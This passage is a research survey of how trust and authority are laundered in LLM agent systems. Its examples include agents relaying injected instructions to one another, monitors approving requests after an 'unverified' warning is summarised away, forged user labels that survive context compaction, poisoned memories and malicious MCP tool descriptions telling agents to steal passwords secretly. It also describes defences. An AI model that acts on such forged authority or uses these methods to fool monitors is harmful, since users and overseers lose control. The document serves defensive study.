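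Agents constantly pass on requests, and they usually paraphrase them. Suppose the accounts office has one agent that reads suppliers' websites and another that makes payments. The first agent reads a page with planted instructions and writes to the second, "Please update this supplier's account before today's payments." The second agent receives only this message, not the page, and often receives it where a user's request would normally go. Even if it is careful, it has no suspicious page to examine. The request is recorded as coming from another of the office's agents, although it originated with whoever planted the instructions.

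*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an orchestrator divides up a job and subagents follow its instructions without independently verifying them. An attacker who compromises one agent doesn't need access to the channels between agents, because the compromised agent sends the malicious instructions through its normal messages. ServiceNow's agent teams passed along the task in Costello's ticket in much the same way.

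Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models are more likely to obey another agent than a user. They gave 18 models command-line access to a computer and tried to get them to decode and run malware. They delivered the request in three ways: directly from the user, in a document the agent retrieved, and in a message from another agent that had retrieved the document.

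| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The evidence is thin, because a single model accounts for the difference in results between requests from a user and requests from another agent. The comparison with documents is more informative, since three models resisted instructions in a document but carried them out when an agent passed them on. But if each of the three was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would change in this direction by chance one time in eight. The three tests also used different agent designs, so the sender wasn't the only difference. The clearest result is that nearly all of these models, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, ran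 malware no matter who asked.

### A claim that loses its warning

Some systems add a safety monitor, a second model that approves or refuses an agent's proposed actions. The monitor often receives a summary of the case instead of the original evidence. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when the summary keeps the claim that somebody authorised an action but drops the warning that nobody verified the claim.

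Hu wrote 40 requests that would be reasonable with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data dashboard. Each monitor saw every request in four versions. The first made no claim about authorisation. The second said that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised, and marked this "UNVERIFIED". The third stated only that the action was authorised, and the fourth marked that same statement "VERIFIED". The monitors were nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two commercially hosted models. The table gives the approval rates for five of the eleven.

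| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the warning, the first four monitors approved bare claims about as often as verified ones, treating claims with no comment on verification as if someone had verified them. Qwen2.5-7B also responded clearly to the warning. The remaining six monitors, including Mistral-7B, approved between 65% and 100% of the requests even with the warning, so their approval rates had little room to rise without it.

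Hu then passed the warning through ordinary software components, with no attacker involved. One model summarised each request, another shortened the summary for storage, and a monitor judged the result. With the original warning, three monitors had approved 0% to 5% of the risky requests. After the two rewrites, they approved 57% to 81%. But the monitors had also refused about half or more of 16 safe requests when they saw the original warning, and they refused none after the rewrites. The warning had made them more cautious about everything, but no better at telling risky requests from safe ones.

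A better summary helped less than one might expect. When Hu used a summariser that kept some wording about verification 98% of the time, two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Many of these summaries described the action as authorised in the main clause and mentioned at the end that verification was not available, so the wording about verification was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

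In one of Hu's variations, labeling a claim with its source did far less to make Qwen2.5-14B cautious than labeling it unverified. The model approved 87% of the risky requests when the note marked the claim as "requester-reported", which identifies the source but doesn't indicate whether anyone checked the claim. It approved 16% when the label was "UNVERIFIED" instead.

Telling the monitors to reject unverified authorisation removed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but made it larger in Qwen2.5-1.5B and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as a separate piece of data, which the monitor would read directly before approving an action. He didn't build or test this.

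Most of these monitors are small and GPT-4o-mini is old, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Hu also wrote the requests, but adding an unsupported claim of authorisation to two sets of requests that other researchers had written raised average approval from 15.6% to 29.8% for harmful prompts and from 53.0% to 73.5% for unsafe actions by agents. A stronger monitor may be less likely to accept an unsupported claim, but it can't recover a warning that an earlier agent has deleted.

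### When merging counts as endorsement

GitHub's integrity filter ranks a stranger's merged code above a project member's comment, which may look like laundering built into the rules. GitHub Next defends the ranking by basing trust on maintainers' endorsements. A maintainer has decided to accept the merged code, and nobody can change a commit once it exists, whereas a member can post a comment without anyone checking it.

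Another argument for the ranking is that if a malicious change gets into the main branch, the project will probably run it and ship it to users, so hiding it from the agent would prevent only a small part of the harm. This is convincing for code that does something harmful when it runs, but less convincing for prose. A computer ignores a code comment or a paragraph in the README file, but an agent reads both. A reviewer may see an odd sentence in a test file, conclude correctly that it can't affect the program, and approve it. The filter then treats the sentence as approved for an agent to read, although the reviewer only considered its effect on the program.

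Review is a check only if merging depends on it. The top level includes commits that a maintainer added directly to the main branch without review. Attackers can also add code directly. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an intruder used a GitHub token with too much access to add malicious code to the repository of Amazon's coding assistant. The code went automatically into a release, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. If such a commit were on a project's main branch, the filter would rank it as merged whether or not anyone had reviewed it. Requiring an approving review before a merge makes the top level much more meaningful, provided that no token or administrator can bypass the requirement.

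The reviewer also has to be independent of the author. One person with two accounts can write a change and approve it, and so can an attacker who has their own account and a maintainer's hijacked one. If a project lets an agent approve changes, an injected instruction in the change could cause the agent to approve it. The merge would then be laundering, because it would raise the text's level without a decision by anyone entitled to raise it.

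Finally, the reviewer and the agent need to see the same text. Reviewers mostly read the changed lines of code, but the merged level also covers the pull request's description. GitHub lets the author edit that description after the merge, and under the documented rules the edited version would still count as merged. A stranger could submit a useful fix, wait for a maintainer to merge it, and then edit the description to include instructions for an agent. An approval label on an issue has the same weakness, since the author can rewrite the issue while the label stays on. The gateway could fix this by recording which version the maintainer saw and dropping the item to its base level after any edit. In the meantime, a project can give its agent the files on the main branch and withhold the pull requests they came from.

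## How summaries and memory lose the author

An agent can hide who wrote outside text without help from a colleague or another agent. This happens whenever it condenses what it has read, because the condensed text appears to have only one author. When a long session nears its context limit, the surrounding software has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Many agents also write notes to a store that later sessions can search. In the accounts office, either process could turn the supplier's email, the colleague's procedure and the clerk's request into one paragraph in the agent's own words.

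Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. It occurs when the same claim, made with different authority behind it, leads to memories that the agent can use interchangeably. For example, an outsider's report that nobody endorsed may be stored as a fact about the user, or the agent's own suggestion may be stored as a standing instruction.

### One sentence from a web page

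Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, followed one sentence through a whole session with pi, an open-source coding agent. The user is Alice, a scripted developer whose tests fail because some software is missing. An attacker controls the web page with the set-up guide and adds a line at the top, beginning with the plain-text label that pi uses for the user's messages. In the rest of the line, he writes as Alice that she has already reviewed the set-up command and that pi can run it without asking. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

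1. pi fetches the guide, so the sentence enters the context inside a tool result. pi reads all 220 lines of the script, tells Alice that it hasn't run it, and saves its own version of the guide without the sentence.
2. Alice asks pi to check the live guide again, which brings in a fresh copy of the sentence.
3. Alice starts compaction. pi's software turns every message into one long string, in which only plain-text labels show who wrote what. The summarising model lists the approval among the user's constraints. It keeps pi's warnings about the script but adds that the user has now approved running it.
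4. The software discards the tool result, which was the only evidence that the sentence came from a web server.
5. Alice asks what's next. Two seconds later pi runs the command, and her computer contacts the attacker's server.

In a paired session without the attacker's line, the summary included an instruction not to run the script until somebody had verified it, and pi asked Alice for approval. Across the experiment, pi ran the command after compaction in three of six sessions with the line and in none of five without it. In another session without the line, pi ran the command before compaction, so it sometimes makes this mistake unaided. The numbers are small, but the paired design makes it likely that the line caused the difference.

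pi's own caution was the main obstacle. In about half the live sessions its refusal survived in the summary. Dabirsiaghi also wrote transcripts containing a thorough security check and a refusal, then added various forgeries, and the agent ran the command in only one of 40 runs. The script in these tests was harmless. In live tests with a script that stole credentials, pi never ran it, even when it believed that Alice had approved it.

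### Flattened conversations

Dabirsiaghi ran the same forged approval through the summarising prompts and conversion code of nine coding agents, using three models and 15 runs per agent. Five of the agents (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) flatten the conversation into a single string, and between 87% and 100% of their summaries recorded the approval as the user's own. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) pass each message to the summariser with its role in a separate field, which an attacker can't write to. None of their summaries attributed the approval to the user.

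Most of the effect came from the forged label. In another test with pi's prompt, the approval gained the user's authority 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it. Developers can therefore fix much of the problem by altering any label-like text in tool results before flattening the conversation.

The false attribution appeared in all three of pi's summaries at every session length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens. The agent acted on it five times out of five in a session of 26,000 tokens, but only two out of five at 263,000. Dabirsiaghi got the same rates when the user really had given the approval, so the agent was apparently more wary of the command in a long summary but no better at detecting the forgery. The share of pi's summaries with the false attribution also stayed at 67% through five rounds of repeated compaction.

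The software still has the user's real messages when the summary comes back, so it can check the summary against them. Dabirsiaghi's version of this check caught 77% of the laundered claims and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate ones. He didn't test it against an attacker who imitates the user's wording, who would probably get past the check more often.

### Notes that outlive the session

Stored notes let an attacker's text influence an agent in later tasks. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, split each test into two tasks. In the first, the agent reads outside text and a model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves the memory while doing something else and may take a risky action the user never requested. For example, a web page recommends resuming workflow PM-A011 for future monitor set-up, and the stored note presents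 this as the user's own workflow.

They measured attack success, the share of malicious cases in which the agent took the unauthorised action. They also measured laundering, the share in which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation.

| Tasks and the model that wrote the memory | Attack success with the raw text stored | Attack success with a summary stored | Laundering |
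|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Invented tasks, Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentDojo tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 8.3% | 99.0% |

The last row covers 96 malicious cases, so about eight attacks succeeded while 95 memories (99%) misrepresented their source. A company that counted only harmful actions would conclude that summarising had made its agent much safer. Xu and colleagues argue that these memories remain dangerous because they now have authority that the outside text lacked. Their other results support this. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for the same tasks, 49% of attacks succeeded, while laundering stayed between 95.8% and 100% for every model they tried. The low attack rate therefore seems to depend on what a particular model writes. Some of the 95 memories may still be harmless, because the summary left out a detail that the attack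 needs.

The source can't be worked out from the text of a finished summary. Xu and colleagues tried a filter that looked for signs of outside origin in the finished memories, and attack success didn't change in any row of their results table. They also asked a model to infer each memory's source. A strict rule blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let through 98.4% of attacks.

The researchers' own defence stores the sources of each claim in a memory separately, where the summarising model can't edit them. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source, and the agent needs the user's recorded confirmation to send, buy or delete anything. No unauthorised action got through while these records were intact. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

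Memory can also create permissions with no attacker involved. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found that models recorded permissions nobody had granted, according to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026). Cerruti and colleagues compared each memory with a hidden ledger of the real permissions. Some of the models updated their memory in steps, seeing only the previous version and the latest events. Such a model can't recover a detail it has lost or distorted, however much space it has. One remedy the researchers tested rebuilds the memory from the full history at regular intervals, which requires keeping that history.

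### Louck's model of laundering

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives a formal account of why some defences fail. He ranks authority in three levels:

untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted

A defence D assigns one of these labels to every memory item x. Let τ be any series of laundering steps, none of which involves real approval by the user or a trusted party. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

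D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

In other words, an attacker can get a higher label for an item just by having it transformed. Louck considers three ways to do this:

- In self-summary, the agent restates the supplier's email in its own note, which then looks like the agent's work.
- In a trusted-tool echo, a company tool returns text that an attacker supplied, and the text appears to come from the company.
- In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants the same account number in several places so that separate sources seem to agree on it.

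He then states three theorems about a small model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts on memories. The first is that untrusted text can cause a consequential action if the gate decides by an item's content, or by a derivation record that laundering can break. The second is that untrusted text can also cause such an action if the system doesn't fix each item's origin when it writes the item. The third is that untrusted text can't cause such an action if authority stays tied to origin and rises only when at least k independent trusted principals support the value or the user freshly authorises the action.

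Louck proved these theorems with a model checker, a program that checks a rule in every state a system can reach. His model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2. With the gate from the third theorem, the checker found 3,270 reachable states and no violation. For the first theorem, it found a short path to a violation: write an untrusted item, paraphrase it, then act on it.

A path to a violation would still exist in a system with more slots and sessions, but the absence of violations covers only the size that the program checked. To cover larger systems, Louck had the checker confirm that no single step can break the safety condition, even from states that the system would never reach. He then argued by hand that this reasoning doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. A complete machine-checked proof covering every size remains to be done. Even that wouldn't show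 that a real product labels its inputs correctly, because the model assumes correct labels.

The first theorem makes sense only for gates that let some memories act, because a gate that refuses everything trivially decides by content and is perfectly safe. In Louck's experiments, a model that scored memories for malice stopped every laundered attack at its strictest setting, but it also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks succeeded.

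### Fixing the origin when the agent writes

Louck's remedy is a monitor outside the model that records each item's origin at the moment of writing. It goes by the channel the item arrived through, such as the user's prompt or an authenticated tool, and ignores what the text claims about itself. Anything the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted. When the accounts agent later tries to pay the supplier's new account, the monitor does the following:

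1. It picks out the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. It checks whether any untrusted memory is pushing that number. If none is, it allows the payment.
3. Otherwise it counts the independent trusted principals that support the number, such as the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. If there are at least k, it allows the payment.
4. If there are too few, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user. This covers one payment with a stated recipient and amount, and works only once.
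5. Without one, it refuses.

Louck compared this design with other kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The laundering column shows the average across the three methods.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each item derives from | 0% | 47% |
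| Capability baseline | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's monitor | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow largely from the design, since a fixed rule given correct labels will return the same answer for any model. The monitor also allowed every legitimate action that had enough support, which is more informative. Where support was missing, the user had to confirm once. Louck doesn't know how often real offices have two independent sources for a routine payment, so the number of confirmations in practice is uncertain. The monitor doesn't intervene in ordinary answers, so a poisoned note can still distort what the agent tells the clerk.

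Tools are a weak point because the monitor trusts a tool's output if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted. A request for a customer record can meet both conditions even if the record came from a public web form, as in the ForcedLeak attack. To avoid this, the company could keep its customer database off the list.

### When the approvers aren't independent

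Louck's rule fails once an attacker controls enough approvers, just as the two-of-three signature rule for expense claims does. He tested it by letting the attacker take over trusted principals and make them vouch for a malicious value.

| Principals under the attacker's control | Approvals required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share a provider, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
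| Two that share a provider, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% |

Two registers protect much better when they are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling each one. If these chances are independent, he has a 0.01², or one in 10,000, chance of controlling both. But if both registers use the same login service, and he has a 0.5% chance of controlling that service, his chance of controlling both is at least 0.5%, which is fifty times higher. Adding possible approvers also weakens the rule. If approval from any two of five independent registers is enough, his chance of controlling at least two is about one in 1,000.

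Louck counts two principals as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The monitor can reject a connected pair only if someone has recorded the connection. In the accounts office, the supplier register and the payment system might show the same new account because a clerk copied it into both from one email. The second approval then adds no evidence, even though nobody has hijacked either system. The rule also can't stop two trusted employees who agree to approve a false account.

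### PerMIT's objection and its alternative

In Louck's comparison, the capability baseline represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which track data as it moves through an agent. Louck's version treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that its failure in this one configuration doesn't show that every such system would fail.

The objection is sound. The baseline does nothing to check stored memory, so its results match the undefended agent's in both columns. They provide little evidence about a capability system that saves its labels along with the data. Louck allows for such a system, writing that a scheme that carried each item's origin through every transformation would be an instance of his own approach.

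PerMIT goes further than Louck's monitor by hiding untrusted memory from the main model. The main model receives only opaque references to stored outside text, and a separate model without tools searches the text. Before an outside value can reach a tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact value to a person or another model to accept or reject. PerMIT initially treats all tool output as untrusted, along with anything the user pastes, such as the supplier's paragraph in the clerk's message.

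Jiang and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove two properties of the single-user design, for sessions of any length. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something accepted at the gate for that tool. Second, the main model behaves identically in two runs with different untrusted memories if the typed inputs, timing, random choices, everything on display and every decision at the gate are the same.

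These guarantees shift the risk to the clerk's approval. If she accepts a criminal's account number, PerMIT will use it. Her approval also lasts longer than under Louck's rule, because PerMIT ties it to the exact value and tool but not to the amount, purpose or date. The agent could use the approved account again for a different payment without asking her.

PerMIT can also let users and agents use a shared memory with a particular tool without checking it themselves, once enough others have accepted it for that tool. Each identity counts once, so attackers can't reach the threshold alone if they control fewer identities than it requires. A false item can still pass if honest reviewers accept it by mistake. In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 directly injected malicious items became available in this way.

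### Keeping the user's words through compaction

Some defences derive an agent's permitted actions from the user's request. Progent, for example, takes the request from the latest user message. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each time the software inserted the summary as a user message. In Dabirsiaghi's test, Codex never attributed the forged approval to the user. An agent can evidently distinguish between speakers while summarising and then give the whole summary the user's role.

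In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a user asks about her spending in March, and a bank transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent uses the summary to derive a new policy, which permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker. Progent normally sets its policy once per session, which would prevent this. But when the policy was fixed at the first request, the agent completed the second task in only seven of 60 cases, compared with 41 when Progent derived a new policy for each request.

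Compaction may lose even a clear instruction from the user. In another test, the user gave her landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, listed a different account as plain information. After compaction, she asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies derived from her own messages never allowed that payment.

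A better summariser would only partly help. Recent models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of 220 summaries that kept it when it came with an injected instruction, but mostly left it unflagged when it appeared as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains this. Let p_L be the probability that a system working only from text accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

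p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the legitimate texts and the forged ones. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they are always distinguishable. If it is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records will also accept at least 85% of forgeries. A forged notice with the usual layout and a plausible account number can bring the distance close to zero.

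Their solution gives the agent and the authoriser different texts. The agent still reads the summary, but the authoriser reads only what the user wrote:

1. When a user's message arrives, the software attaches a cryptographic tag that the agent can't forge.
2. At compaction, the software copies all the user's messages word for word and seals the complete list in order.
3. Before anyone derives a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If anything is wrong, the agent gets no permissions at all.

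The tags alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could replay an old request or leave out a later message that cancelled it. In 40 attacked sessions without the gate, seven attacks succeeded after compaction. With the gate, none succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. When the agent received the summary as a tool result, it completed 19 of the user's tasks, compared with 27 in the original sessions without compaction. When it worked from the user's messages alone, it completed 26, and one attack succeeded, which had also succeeded without compaction.

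On October 15, 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex. The reviewer that checks risky actions against what the user authorised now attributes summaries to the assistant. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary to request a payment to the attacker, the older version approved the payment in five of 33 trials and the newer one in none. Their imitation of this approach worked as well as the gate within a single running program, but failed when an attacker could replay messages through a saved file the agent could edit. The gate's tags and sealed list prevent such replays.

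The gate preserves what the user said, including any decision to rely on someone else. If the clerk tells the agent to pay whatever account the supplier's letter gives, her instruction is authentic but the letter determines the account, so the system has to authenticate the letter separately. Both versions of Codex's reviewer approved the attacker's payment in two of 33 trials in which the user had told the agent to follow the landlord's notice.

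## Trust labels that go out of date

Four things can change after a system assigns a trust label and leave it stale:

- **The author's position.** A company puts an outside contractor on its list of trusted GitHub users, and later her contract ends. GitHub doesn't mention an expiry date for this list in its documentation, so her issues apparently stay at the approved level until somebody removes her name.
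- **Control of the account.** Microsoft describes an attack on Mastra, a framework for building agents. The attackers took over the account of a maintainer who could publish Mastra's packages and used it to release versions that installed malware. The account kept its name and its rights throughout, much as the expired domain in the ForcedLeak attack kept its place on Salesforce's list.
- **The content.** Agents could send email with a tool called postmark-mcp, which worked properly for 15 versions. According to the security company Koi, version 1.0.16 then began secretly copying every email to the developer's own server.
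- **The circumstances.** An accounts office lets outside auditors direct its agent during the annual audit. When the audit ends, the auditors have the same jobs and the same accounts, but the office no longer has a reason to let them give orders.

Each kind of change that can make a trust label out of date needs a different check. Staff records show who has left, but not who has lost control of an account. Comparing two versions of a file reveals an edit, but it can't show that an audit has ended.

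### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it still held. Agents are especially exposed because the model takes time to choose an action after reading its input. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this problem in agents that use a web browser, where the page can change while the model is working and the browser offers no way to check the page and click in a single step.

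Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts on the assumption that nobody has changed it. They identified these tasks by hand and didn't attack them, so the number shows how common the opportunity is, not how easily someone could exploit it. They also built tools that combine the check with the action, so the model doesn't run in between. This cut the average gap between check and action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in tests on a simulated Slack workspace.

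Months may pass between the check behind a trust label and the moment the system relies on that label. Combining two tool calls doesn't help if the check took place last year, so the system has to repeat the check, and it can make a mistake when it does.

### Lockdown mode and the first user's credentials

GitHub's lockdown mode withholds text from people without push access, so it has to look up who has that access. When one server handles many users over the web, it should do each lookup with the credentials of the user who is asking, because people can see different repositories. Until June 2026 it didn't. GitHub's own advisory on the flaw, numbered GHSA-pjp5-fpmr-3349 and reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, explains how this happened. With names added, the steps are:

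1. Alice is the first person to use the server after it starts. The server creates a cache for its lookups and gives the cache Alice's credentials.
2. Bob connects. The server prepares his credentials, finds that the cache already exists, and discards them.
3. Bob's agent requests an issue. The server uses Alice's credentials to judge whether Bob's agent may see it.
4. The server does the same for every later user until somebody restarts it.

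The advisory lists three consequences:

- The server always takes Alice to be the person viewing the content. One of its checks compares a login name with the viewer's, so it gives wrong results for everyone else.
- The server sees repositories as Alice does. If Bob can see a private repository and she can't, the server may get its visibility or its collaborators wrong. It could then pass an outsider's text to Bob's agent as safe.
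- If Alice's credentials expire or somebody revokes them, every lookup fails. This breaks lockdown protection for all users until a restart.

The last of these is perverse because a company normally cancels a departing employee's credentials to make itself safer, but here doing so would disable a protection for all her colleagues. The advisory doesn't specify whether the server would then withhold all the text or let it through.

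NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists GitHub as its source and versions 0.22.0 up to the fix in 1.1.2 as affected. The advisory includes a short program that requests the cache for two users and gets the same one both times. The result proves the mix-up but doesn't demonstrate an attack on a model.

### Tools that change after approval

A user usually approves an MCP tool once, but whoever runs the tool can change its description later. The model receives that description as guidance on how to use the tool, so changing it can give the model new instructions.

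*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) documents a case from August 2026. A server called productivity-suite offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's calls and changed the tools' descriptions after the third. The new descriptions told the agent to look for passwords and keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. Anyone who tested the tools only briefly would have seen only the harmless descriptions. The account behind the server opened 23 related pull requests on other people's projects within 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged them when Fogel checked, so the case is good evidence of the method but not of any theft.

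Fogel recommends that client software save a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes, which could mean asking often. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, counted how many approvals different rules would have required across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. Their own rule is based only on the inputs a tool accepts, and requires new approval when a change might let the agent do something new or when the rule can't determine whether it does. For example, one tool for running commands gained an option to choose which program interprets them. Old requests still worked, but a restriction written for one interpreter might no longer be effective.

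The table gives their counts for tools that users had already approved, and applies each rule to the two malicious tools.

| When the client asks again | Approvals needed | productivity-suite | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | Caught | Missed |
| After any change to the inputs | 1,197 | Missed | Missed |
| When the inputs may give new authority | 645 | Missed | Missed |
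| When old requests may stop working | 617 | Missed | Missed |

Only the strictest rule would have caught productivity-suite, because Fogel reports changes to its descriptions and prompts but not to its inputs. That rule triggers 807 questions about changes to descriptions or titles alone, and people who face so many will probably approve them without reading. The rule that triggers a question only when old requests may stop working produces nearly as many questions as the researchers' own rule, yet it triggers none for 412 changes that widen what a tool can do.

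None of the rules would have caught postmark-mcp, because the developer added one line of code without changing the definition. Users who had pinned their installation to version 1.0.15 would have been safe. Users can't pin a remote server like productivity-suite, because its operator decides what it runs. Withdrawing a bad version also leaves installed copies running. Koi notes that postmark-mcp kept sending out emails after its developer deleted it from npm.

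In practice, clients rarely require a new approval when a tool's inputs widen. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026, including Claude Code and VS Code, and found none that did, though they couldn't determine how two of them behave.

Most changes are ordinary maintenance, which makes the malicious ones harder to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. About 51% had changed their advertised description, packages or web addresses, and 4.2% had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a change like the one in productivity-suite wouldn't appear there.

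### Edits to an approved issue

A GitHub issue's author can also edit it after it has been approved. GitHub's documentation on integrity filtering doesn't cover whether an edit removes the approval label, so a project should assume the label stays on.

A project could write a small program that removes the label after every edit. This would shorten the gap between check and use but not eliminate it, because an agent might still read the new text in the seconds before the program runs.

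### Sleeper channels

An attacker's text can also wait in an agent's memory until the agent's own user sets it off. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, use the term "sleeper channel" for text that enters by one route, stays as a note, skill, file or scheduled job, and takes effect later by another route. They trace an example through the code of OpenClaw:

1. An attacker emails the user a tip about a daily health check for her computer. The tip contains a web address that he controls.
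2. The agent summarises the email in its memory and keeps the address.
3. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, and it accepts this one because the owner asked for it.

Their defence gives each piece of content a tag with three parts: the channel it came through, the principal behind it (here, whoever sent it) and the device. Anything the agent derives from tagged content inherits the tags of all its sources. If Π(y) is the set of tags on an item y that draws on x_1 to x_n, then

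Π(y) = Π(x_1) ∪ … ∪ Π(x_n)

Let T be the set of tags the owner trusts. A gate outside the model allows an action a with lasting effects only if

Π(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action

The owner chooses which people and devices to trust, because trusting a whole channel such as email would include strangers. When she approves an action, her approval covers only its exact sources, details and destination. It works once and expires. She gives it through a separate device that the model can't write to. In the example, the scheduled job inherits the attacker's tag, so the gate blocks it unless she approves his address.

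Maloyan and Namiot first tested the attack without the gate, on one unnamed model that was given OpenClaw's written warning about outside content. The model scheduled a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. Their code for the gate passes 42 tests, including one that checks that it blocks this attack. The code covers five of the ten points in an agent's software where the full design needs a check. They haven't yet measured how well it works in a real deployment or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

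The interruptions could be frequent, because the gate treats everything the model has read since the session began as a source of each new action. Once the agent opens one stranger's email, the owner has to approve every later action with lasting effects.

The design handles changes in trust well because the tags record only where text came from, and when the agent acts, the gate looks up whom the owner currently trusts. If she stops trusting a contractor, every note based on his text should immediately become untrusted, whereas a stored "approved" label would stay unchanged.

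### How many labels are stale

A simple model shows how much regular checks help. Suppose authors lose their standing at a rate of λ a year, and a company rechecks every label at intervals of T years. At a time t after a check, the share of stale labels is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With λ = 0.2, about 18% of authors lose their standing within a year. For a company with 2,000 labelled authors, the results are:

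| Time between checks | Average stale share | Average number of stale labels |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 9.4% | 187 |
| One month | 0.8% | 17 |
| One day | 0.03% | 0.5 |

For short intervals, the share is close to λT/2, so checking twice as often halves it.

In the model, every author is equally likely to lose standing at any time, the company replaces those who do, and each check finds every stale label. Real departures often come in groups, as in layoffs. The model also counts stale labels without weighting them by potential harm, though one resentful former administrator may do more harm than a hundred retired clerks.

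Rechecks typically miss hijacked accounts because they rely on staff records, which still show the employee in her job. The number of hijacked accounts depends on how long attackers go unnoticed, not on T. With the figures used earlier, the company has at least one hijacked account about 6% of the time if detection takes 11 days, and 28% if it takes 60. Moving from yearly to daily checks would cut the other stale labels from 187 to about 0.5, but would not change either percentage. A hijacked account is also more likely to cause harm than a former employee's account, because an attacker controls it and most people who leave a job do no harm.

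### Expiry, revocation and rechecking

An expiry date works even if nobody notices a change. The accounts office could have the auditors' authority lapse on the last day of the audit. But honest authors' labels expire too. If all 2,000 labels lasted a month, somebody would have to do 24,000 renewals a year and would probably soon stop checking them closely.

Revoking trust in one author takes effect as soon as someone orders it and doesn't affect the others. But someone first has to learn of a reason to revoke it, and the change has to reach every copy. Copilot, for instance, kept using Eve's report for about 42 seconds after it was deleted.

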